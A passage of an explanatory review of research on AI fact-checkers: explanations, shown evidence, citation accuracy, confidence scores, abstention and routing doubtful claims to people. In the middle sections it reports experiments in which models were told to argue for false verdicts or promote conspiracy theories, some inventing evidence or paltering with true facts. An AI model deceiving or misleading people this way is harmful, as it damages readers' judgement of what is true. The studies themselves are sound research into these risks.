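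Caution is also less useful when the AI is more accurate. If the AI were right 90% of the time and participants accepted its correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before, those who saw reasoning traces would be 72% accurate and those who saw both sides 66%. The two-sided explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment had the same drawback.

Participants were poor judges of which explanations had helped them. They said that 83% of the after-the-fact explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written those explanations. They said the same of only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged it correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 67% when they found the trace unhelpful.

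### False explanations of news headlines

People usually know more about the news than about university-level integrals, so they might be harder to mislead about headlines. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,192 Americans. About half judged headlines, and the rest judged trivia. For each statement, the researchers had GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because", regardless of which was correct. They then selected coherent explanations.

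Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw the AI's verdict, and could then change the rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.7. Adding an explanation for the verdict raised belief in false headlines by another 0.3 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.7, so most of the harm came from the verdict itself.

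Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because honest explanations often confirmed what people already thought, so there was less to change. The result does not necessarily mean people find false arguments more convincing than true ones.

Some deceptive explanations worked less well because they were not *logically valid*, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if the explanation were true. For example, one false headline was that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3's argument for believing it was that the organisation was launching a bus tour for a campaign with a different name. Even if that tour existed, it would not show that Planned Parenthood had announced the event in the headline.

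Belief in false headlines was about 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid. Danry and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to spot faulty logic. That is sensible, but the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines, so some of the difference may come from the headlines themselves. People who did better on a test of careful thinking showed no sign of resisting deceptive explanations better. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

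Danry and colleagues asked GPT-3 to argue for wrong verdicts. An ordinary fact-checker isn't instructed to do this, but when it reaches a wrong verdict, its explanation will argue for that verdict in much the same way.

### Misleading people with accurate facts

An argument can also mislead without stating anything false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false.

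The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

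In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. Telling the model to be accurate reduced its ability to promote the theories by about two-thirds but barely affected its debunking. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it once it began presenting accurate information.

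When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard version's effect. Costello and colleagues attribute this to *paltering*, using true statements to create a false impression. For example, the AI could mention a real government secret and leave out the facts that made a conspiracy unlikely. A fact-checker's explanation could likewise mislead a reader who checked every sentence and found no errors.

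The fourth experiment allowed four leading models of the time to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 increased belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and reduced belief by 14 points. The difference suggests that developers can build a chatbot that resists instructions to mislead.

Some of the results were more favourable to the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory lowered their belief in it by at least 40 points, while only 7% of those who heard arguments for one raised theirs by that much. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell to about six points below its starting level. The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about the theory. Debunking cut the share who would post in favour of it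 by 24 percentage points, while promoting the theory had much less effect on their posts. The researchers suggest that people are more cautious about sharing a claim than about believing it.

### A friendly tone and a button to verify

A chatbot's tone can also persuade people, although it doesn't indicate whether the answer is right. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar gave 477 people a supposed health assistant that answered their questions with false information. People found it more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. The conversational tone weakened the stereotype, described earlier, that AI lacks human judgement.

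McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that one of the falsehoods was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some participants saw a small warning icon beside the answer. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported it, which one group had to use and another could choose to use. A final group had no way to verify the answer.

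The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the information, which nearly half did when it was optional. Those who chose to click may have been more sceptical already, but prior scepticism could not explain who clicked when everyone had to.

The button made verification easy, as Fok and Weld recommend. However, the chatbot gave only false information, so the experiment cannot show whether the button helps people tell true from false or just makes them more suspicious.

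### The case for explanations

Fact-checkers still have good reasons to explain their verdicts. Explanations can save readers a lot of time, as they did in Si and colleagues' experiment. They can also reveal mistakes that readers couldn't see from the verdict alone. If an explanation contradicts itself or gives a reason unrelated to the claim, the reader has grounds to doubt the verdict.

Persuasion is also useful when the verdict is right, because people often reject correct verdicts. Someone who half believes a conspiracy theory is unlikely to abandon it because a chatbot replies "FALSE". Costello and colleagues' debunking conversations changed people's beliefs with specific facts and arguments.

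*In Search of Verifiability* argues that, for a single decision, an explanation that is easy to check can help even if the AI reached its answer some other way. A partial explanation can also be useful. Fok and Weld expect that drawing 90% of the route through a maze would still help, because the reader would have only the last part to work out. A fact-checker could point out the one date or figure that its verdict depends on, so that a reader with ten seconds to spare knows what to check.

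## Showing the evidence instead of the answer

A reader who knows which date or figure to check still has to find it in a source. If a fact-checker shows the source, readers can judge the claim for themselves and may notice if the AI has misread something. But reading takes time, and the source may be unreliable or leave out something important.

### Links, passages and full documents

Fact-checkers can present evidence in many ways. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of research on AI text that cites evidence, lists six, including quotations, highlighting and short in-text citations.

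Ways of showing evidence differ mainly in how much work they leave for the reader. A link takes up little space, but the reader has to open the page and find the relevant part. A quoted passage is quick to read, but it contains only what the software selected. A full document provides the context but takes the longest to read.

Context matters for claims like the turbine meme, which cut a real quotation short. An AI could have copied the same few words accurately and still supported the false claim.

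### Documents in the same window

Warren and colleagues' experiment with the turbine claim made full documents unusually easy to read, because both opened beside the AI's verdict. Participants judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. The AI was right about half of them, and its stated certainty was above 50% for half of the eight.

One group saw a written explanation that justified the verdict, and another saw one that explained the AI's uncertainty by pointing out where the evidence agreed or conflicted. A third group saw no explanation. Everyone could either use the AI's prediction or "do more research".

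| Type of explanation | Used correct predictions | Used wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| **All participants** | **73.4%** | **35.7%** |

The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. Overall, about two-thirds of the predictions that participants used were right. Participants used 62.6% of the high-certainty predictions and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

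Most participants took the evidence seriously. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, compared with 52% for the explanation and 20% for their own knowledge.

Explanations replaced some reading. 83% of participants without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. But the explanations did not noticeably increase over-reliance, perhaps because they referred to specific parts of the documents, which made misreadings easier to spot.

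These results are encouraging, but every group had access to the documents, so we can't tell whether the documents caused them. The study also included only four correct and four wrong verdicts, so some of the difference may come from the particular claims.

Because participants could choose to "do more research", we also don't know whether they would have reached the right answer. Warren and colleagues originally asked people whether each claim was true or false. In early trials, people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit. These changes made sense for a study of reliance on AI. But for someone who just wants to know whether a claim is true, reading the documents and ignoring the AI may be a good approach.

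### Full text, passages or an AI explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared different kinds of supporting information. They asked 162 people to check details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong, because the researchers had asked the AI to produce some plausible mistakes.

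One group checked the answers against the full article. Another saw three paragraphs chosen by a keyword search, and a third saw only an AI explanation.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
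| Correct answers accepted (estimated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The estimates in the last two rows follow from the accuracy and acceptance figures if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw AI explanations missed about three times as many errors as people who saw passages. They were just as confident in their judgements and had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers.

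People who saw passages had the opposite problem and rejected about 16% of the correct answers. Three paragraphs may not always have contained enough to confirm an answer. The type of support made little difference to accuracy on simple facts, such as a study's location, but for lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with AI explanations.

The best choice also depends on how accurate the AI is. If it were right 90% of the time and people accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before, overall accuracy would be about 92% with explanations, 89% with full articles and 84% with passages. But out of every 100 answers, people would accept about six wrong ones with explanations and two with passages. For a medical database, where an undetected error could do serious harm, passages might still be the better choice.

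Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer, but they had asked that AI to justify the answer. This may have made the explanations seem more independent than they were. The researchers also excluded articles where participants barely looked at the supporting information, so the results apply only to people who use it.

Google DeepMind's experiments with raters likewise found more appropriate reliance when people saw evidence without the AI's verdict.

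### Search results

Search results can also help people notice errors. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people to rate AI answers to questions such as what happens if you swallow gum. Some answers were accurate, some contained a small error (gum often blocks the intestines), and some contained an absurd one (gum tickles your organs until you laugh).

One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results, and a third had to run a search themselves. All three groups rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

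| Type of answer | No search results | Fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Small error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Large error | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results made people more sceptical of wrong answers, whether they searched for themselves or the AI supplied the results. Only searching for themselves led people to rate accurate answers higher, and it made them the most confident in those ratings. The two groups saw results of similar quality, so Nahar and colleagues suggest people may be suspicious when an AI supplies evidence for its own answer.

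But the benefits were modest. Even with search results, people rated answers with small errors above the middle of the scale. The conditions were favourable, because about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer. Nahar and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that searching online can make misinformation seem more believable.

Search results also lowered the AI's overall rating. People who saw them gave it about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55 from people who saw the same kinds of answers without them. A company that wants good ratings may therefore have little incentive to make its chatbot's mistakes easier to find.

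### Links that few people open

Most chatbots provide links, which help less if nobody opens them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers. An AI called Theta suggested an answer to each question and was wrong half the time.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
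|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which probably explains why participants often found Theta's wrong answers more plausible. Links alone made participants agree more with correct answers and less with wrong ones. Adding an explanation removed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

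When links were available, people opened one only about 26% of the time, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the links. People chose whether to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Even those who clicked were usually wrong in these cases, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

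Chatbot users often open few of the references they are given. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people using ChatGPT opened about 12% of its references and hovered over about 22%. The rates were no higher for the other chatbots it tested, but users were still satisfied with the answers.

The much higher rate in Warren and colleagues' experiment may be due to the documents opening in the same window. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) also concludes that how a chatbot presents its sources affects whether people check them. But Warren's participants were explicitly given a fact-checking task, so the layout may not explain the whole difference.

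Links can persuade people who don't open them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. Adding references increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Broken or invented links increased trust just as much as valid ones. The experiment did not measure whether people judged the answers correctly, but links that increase trust whether or not they work do little to help people decide which answers to believe.

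### How often citations fail

A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the answer. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected 7,583 AI Overviews in March and April 2026 and used a language model to compare 98,020 claims with the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and gave conflicting information about 1.4%. For example, one overview said the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its source described the mission looping around the Moon without entering orbit.

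The 11.0% figure is probably too high. Xu and colleagues could not read cited social media posts, and some pages, such as weather forecasts, had changed before the check. If the unread posts supported every claim they might have, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. An unsupported claim may also be true. But 58% of the overviews contained at least one claim that the check marked as unsupported, so readers could encounter the problem fairly often.

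Better sources alone would not solve this, because a source's credibility had little to do with whether the overview represented it accurately. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about research agents, which search the web and write long reports. In one system, it traced 84.7% of the errors in the final report to the main agent, which wrote the report, not to the agents that supplied the information.

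Error rates vary with the system and the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In another benchmark, the best agent scored 65% for citation quality.

Exact quotations are easier to check, but they may not fully support the claims they accompany. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to answer 222 clinical questions and support every claim with a quotation from medical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 supplied accurate quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but they fully supported only 37.1%. Most of the other quotations supported part of the claim. The best model, GPT-5 mini, fully supported 78.3% of its claims.

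A partly supported claim may be true, but a reader who recognises half of it in the quotation may assume that the quotation supports the rest.

### Misleading evidence

An answer can match its source and still be wrong because the source is unreliable. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) had four chatbots check 100 claims on subjects that attract misinformation. The share of rated sources that were credible ranged from 71% for GPT-5 to 86% for Perplexity. Most of the others had mixed reputations, and only about 1% to 2% had low credibility.

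Those few bad sources were spread over many answers. About one in seven ChatGPT conversations cited at least one disinformation site, compared with about one in 25 for Perplexity and Qwen Chat. The four chatbots cited such sites around 130 times on the war in Ukraine, and about three-quarters of those citations were to sites linked to Russian propaganda. Some answers may have cited these sites to show where a false story came from, but a reader who sees only the link can't tell.

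Several sources may also repeat the same mistake. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined pages cited by four AI search engines in response to 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the 19,154 pages that detection software could assess, it labelled about 16% as AI-generated, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026). The software makes mistakes, and AI-written pages can be accurate. But if an AI wrote three pages from the same false report, the three citations would wrongly look like independent confirmation.

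Selective retrieval is harder to notice because every passage can be real and relevant. Irons and colleagues used a keyword search to find paragraphs that resembled the AI's answer. This is a sensible way to find support for a correct answer, but if the answer is wrong, it could miss the paragraph that shows why. Warren and colleagues warn that an AI could also mislead people by cherry-picking evidence, especially from documents too long to read in full.

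People may also judge evidence by its appearance. Warren and colleagues hid the names of sources so that participants would not rely on the sources' reputations, and told them that all the documents were reasonably reliable. Participants found this frustrating and looked for clues in the writing style and the use of statistics. One said they usually accepted the verdict if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", even though they could not see the sources' names. Precise figures can make a passage easier to check, but they can also make an unreliable passage look authoritative.

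### Design choices

The simplest improvement is to show the most relevant passage beside the verdict instead of relying on people to open a link. The passage should include enough surrounding text to reveal a misleading quotation, and the full document should be one click away. This context matters most for summaries and other claims that depend on several parts of a document.

An AI fact-checker should also name the source of each passage. Hiding the name may be useful in an experiment, but ordinary readers need it to judge whether the source is reliable, and professional fact-checkers need it to document their work.

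Software can easily check whether a link works and whether a quotation appears in the source before anyone sees the evidence. Checking whether the quotation supports the whole claim is harder, but it can be worthwhile. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues searched the same guidelines again for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. If a second search finds no support, the fact-checker should remove the claim or clearly mark it as unsupported.

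The search should also look for evidence against the verdict. These experiments did not test that remedy, but searching only for passages that resemble the answer can miss evidence that contradicts it.

Whether to include an explanation depends on how accurate the AI is and how much harm its errors could do. At the rates Kim and colleagues measured, if an AI were right 90% of the time, people using it would be right about 74% of the time with links and an explanation, and 69% with links alone, though links alone would help them catch more of the AI's mistakes. For everyday questions, a short explanation that points to specific passages is probably the better choice. When a missed error could do serious harm, people should see the passages and make their own judgement before they see the AI's.

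## Confidence scores, abstention and passing hard claims to people

Few people have time to read passages for every claim. A confidence score could help them choose which verdicts to check, and help a platform decide which to publish automatically and which to pass to a person. But the score has to be accurate, and its users have to understand what it means.

### Calibration

A fact-checker is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often its verdicts are right. About 75% of the verdicts it gives with 75% confidence, for instance, should be right. This invented example compares two systems that each gave 1,000 verdicts with the same confidence scores.

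| Confidence | Verdicts | Right, well-calibrated system | Right, overconfident system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 475 (95%) | 425 (85%) |
| 75% | 300 | 225 (75%) | 195 (65%) |
| 55% | 200 | 110 (55%) | 100 (50%) |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **810** | **720** |

Researchers often summarise these gaps as the *expected calibration error*, the average difference between confidence and accuracy, with each row weighted by its number of verdicts. For the overconfident system, it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 percentage points.

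A well-calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which verdicts to check. For example, a system that is right 81% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every verdict a score of 81%. Right verdicts also need to get higher scores than wrong ones, which researchers call *discrimination*. Developers can often fix poor calibration by rescaling the scores, for instance by displaying 85% whenever an overconfident system produces 95%, but rescaling cannot separate right verdicts from wrong ones if both get the same scores.

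### Where confidence scores come from

One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-verifier 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. If 24 of 30 usable answers agreed on that verdict, its confidence was 80%. These scores were fairly well calibrated. But running a model 50 times takes a lot of compute, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will get a high confidence score for a wrong verdict.

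Another method uses the model's internal probabilities. A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) separately add up the probabilities of the tokens that mean "true" and of those that mean "false". In most cases their score is the difference between the two totals, so a model that gives "true" 70% and "false" 30% scores 0.4.

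This requires only one answer, but *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that outsiders may not have access to a commercial model's probabilities. Models that reason at length before answering also tend to be nearly certain by the time they reach a verdict. *Veri-R1* (2025) found this pattern in two claim-checking models. Their verdicts that evidence supported or refuted a claim were right more often when they were more confident, but their verdicts that there was not enough information were not.

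The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is. Wang and colleagues tested five models and found that their stated confidence was consistently too high. For GPT-4o-mini on one set of claims, the calibration error was 39 points. It fell to 21 when the researchers combined token probabilities with a comparison of the explanations the model gave when it assumed the claim was true and when it assumed the claim was false.

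Some newer models are much better than others at judging how likely they are to be right. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models guessed who had written a text and stated their confidence. Fewer than 0.5% of the answers from Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence but was right only 5% of the time. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models did a guessing task about authors' ages. Their stated confidence was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. A confidence score of 80% can therefore mean quite different things on two chatbots.

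Confidence scores are even less informative on difficult questions. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested five models on medical questions. On one standard set, a randomly chosen right answer from GLM-5.1 had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 84% of the time. On specialist questions, the figure was 54% for GLM-5.1, barely better than chance, and 41% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. None of these three studies tested fact-checking, but if fact-checkers behave the same way, their scores will be least informative on the claims they most often get wrong.

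### How people read the scores

A confidence score can also mislead people who misunderstand what it measures. For *When Should I Trust This?*, researchers interviewed eight American chatbot users. Some thought a percentage was the chance the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that a very confident AI had already checked its answer, so they didn't need to check it again. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

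Someone who understands confidence scores may still be misled by them, because calibration, like accuracy, is an average. Scores can be well calibrated overall but too low for text and too high for images.

The same researchers surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month. Most wanted to know when a chatbot was unsure, with 79% wanting this for health questions and 77% for legal ones. But asking a chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways they checked an answer. They more often looked for other information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources.

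In an experiment, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question correctly or incorrectly. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw source icons, with or without confident or doubtful wording, or a label, speech bubble or percentage that indicated high or low confidence. Participants rated the chatbot, found out whether it was right, and rated it again.

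The indicators slightly changed people's first impressions. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. Percentages produced the lowest initial trust, even though most interviewees had said they preferred them. Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

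People understandably ignored the confidence marking once they knew the answer. Their first impressions are more relevant to fact-checking, because readers usually have to decide before anyone tells them who was right. The researchers assigned high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike. The high-confidence marking made both seem more accurate, and people could not tell when it was misleading. The experiment shows that a badly calibrated indicator can mislead people, but not how much a well-calibrated one would help. It also measured opinions of the chatbot, not whether people followed its advice.

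Trust fell further when a wrong answer came with high confidence, so the researchers suggest that chatbots should lean towards understating their confidence. That might protect a chatbot's reputation, but it could also lead people to doubt correct verdicts, which they already do too often.

### Declining to answer

A fact-checker can abstain instead of giving a doubtful verdict with a low score. Researchers describe such a system by its *coverage*, the share of claims it answers, and its *selective accuracy*, the share of those answers that are right.

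Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a fact-checker based on GPT-5.4 that could answer "uncertain". It gave a verdict on 89 of 95 claims (93.7% coverage) and was right about 87 of those 89 (97.8% selective accuracy). Another version of GPT-5.4, which searched the web and had to give a verdict on every claim, was right about 93 of the 95. Both systems made two mistakes, but the one that could abstain also left six claims unanswered.

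Yang acknowledges that the simpler system did better overall, but argues that abstaining is a sensible precaution when evidence is weak. Five of the six unanswered claims rested on ordinary web pages, news or forums, but so did most of the answered ones. The test was probably too easy to show the value of abstaining, since GPT-5.4 got 92 claims right without searching.

Abstention reduces mistakes only if the system abstains on claims it would otherwise get wrong. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes earlier research in which large models tended to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining when they had too little information. Small models sometimes abstained or made mistakes even when they had enough. The wording of the instructions also matters. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of AI systems that check citations, changing it raised one model's share of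 "uncertain" answers from 2.0% to 8.7%. A developer cannot assume that a model will abstain at the right rate without testing it with the instructions it will use.

For an ordinary reader, an abstention may be no better than having no fact-checker, and "unsure" verdicts have had inconsistent effects on what readers believe. A platform or newsroom can make better use of an abstention by passing the claim to a person.

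### Routing uncertain claims to people

Suppose a platform accepts the AI's verdict whenever its confidence is above a threshold and asks people to judge the remaining claims. If *q* is the share of claims that go to people:

combined accuracy = (1 − *q*) × (AI accuracy on the claims it keeps) + *q* × (people's accuracy on the claims they receive)

The gain over using the AI for every claim is *q* multiplied by people's accuracy minus the AI's, both measured on the claims people receive. People can therefore improve the results even if they are less accurate than the AI overall, as long as they are more accurate on the claims where it has low confidence.

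Jain and colleagues tested this with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Trained raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The AI fact-verifier, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged 87.7% of them correctly. The 475 less specialised raters recruited for the experiment were right 75.1% of the time on average. Each sentence had five or six ratings, and the majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time.

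The AI's confidence was 62% or lower for 280 of the 1,918 sentences. It was correct on 60.5% of these, while the raters' majority verdict was correct on 71.3%. Passing these sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The formula gives the same gain, since 280/1,918 × 10.8 points is about 1.6 points.

That is about 30 more correct verdicts. At the raters' average speed, collecting five or six ratings for each of the 280 sentences would take about 60 hours, or two hours for each extra correct verdict. Having people rate every sentence would take about 420 hours and produce worse results than the AI alone.

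The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences. A range of other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, which suggests that the gain was not just due to a lucky choice of threshold.

### What to show the people who decide

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people judge the sentences it was unsure about. They compared ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, the quotations it chose as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. One of these groups saw a "debate", with two AI outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

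The published figures for five of the groups show how the displays differed on the 280 least certain sentences.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
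| Debate | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures in its row. These are accuracy rates for individuals, so they are lower than the rates for the majority verdicts reported above.

The only display that made people significantly more accurate overall showed evidence without a verdict. This display helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but made them much less accurate than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

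People who saw the AI's full output with its confidence score were right 84% of the time when the AI was right, but they still over-relied on it when it was wrong. A verdict and confidence score without reasoning also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone made people somewhat less accurate when the AI was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers suspect that people may have ignored the debate and the plain search results. The debate contained twice as much text as any other display. But people who saw only search results took longer than any other group, so they may have read the results and not found them useful.

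Showing evidence alone worked well partly because the AI was wrong about so many of these sentences. If people responded to each display in the same way on other claims, they would judge more accurately with the more persuasive display, which adds reasoning and a verdict, once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, accepting the AI's verdict without asking anyone would be more accurate still, so the more persuasive display would be the best choice only in the narrow range between those two figures.

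Paying people for accuracy made less difference than the maze experiments might suggest. Raters in some groups could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. With this bonus, unaided raters were more accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it.

The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw only search results and evidence. Their majority verdict was correct for 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy with routing to 91.3%, significantly better than routing to unaided raters. However, many of the people with evidence had probably done the task before, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

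### When raters get better

A later round of experiments suggests that practice matters. Unaided raters from the same pool averaged 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%. Jain and colleagues attribute this mainly to experience, although weaker raters may also have dropped out. On the 280 least certain sentences, individual raters were right 74.1% of the time without any help, close to the 75.1% that individuals had averaged with evidence in the previous round.

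Seeing evidence no longer made a significant difference to these practised raters' accuracy. With routing, overall accuracy was 90.3% when they worked unaided and 90.5% when they saw evidence. The fullest display, with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A company that tested this display only on beginners would have found no clear harm and missed the drop in accuracy among experienced staff.

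Routing still helped even with the fullest display, as combined accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The practised raters helped mainly because they made different mistakes from the AI, and the display reduced that advantage by drawing them towards the AI's answers.

### A wider range of tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) report a follow-up, also directed by Jain, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They compared GPT-5-mini with more than 400 people on questions about general knowledge, long documents, factual research and deception by AI systems. On the 952 questions used to test routing, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Routing questions by confidence gave a combined score of 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

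Perfect routing could have produced a larger gain of nearly nine points, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. But the AI's confidence was often as high for its wrong answers as for its right ones, so it did not show which questions to pass to people.

The results were better for the task most like fact-checking, in which people and the AI researched factual questions. Routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, a difference of only three questions. The questions that people got right and the AI got wrong were all simple lookups, such as finding the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. The AI did better when it had to combine several facts. Sorting questions by type might therefore work better than sorting them by confidence, but this would need testing on new questions.

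Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the questions the AI was least confident about. They showed 46 people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On 122 test questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy, unaided | 43.5% | 19.3% |
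| People's accuracy with the two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| How often people adopted an AI suggestion | 77% | 61% |

People adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time even when the AI's own answer was wrong, and were then right in only 22% of cases. The researchers call this over-reliance. It does not meet the stricter test in the earlier work, because people were no less accurate on these questions than they had been without help. The suggestions mostly helped people recognise correct answers and did little to help them notice wrong ones. People also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

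Unaided individuals were right on only 28.4% of these questions, a lower share than the AI. A question that is hard for an AI may be even harder for someone without specialist knowledge, so an AI's low confidence alone is not a good reason to pass a claim to whoever is available.

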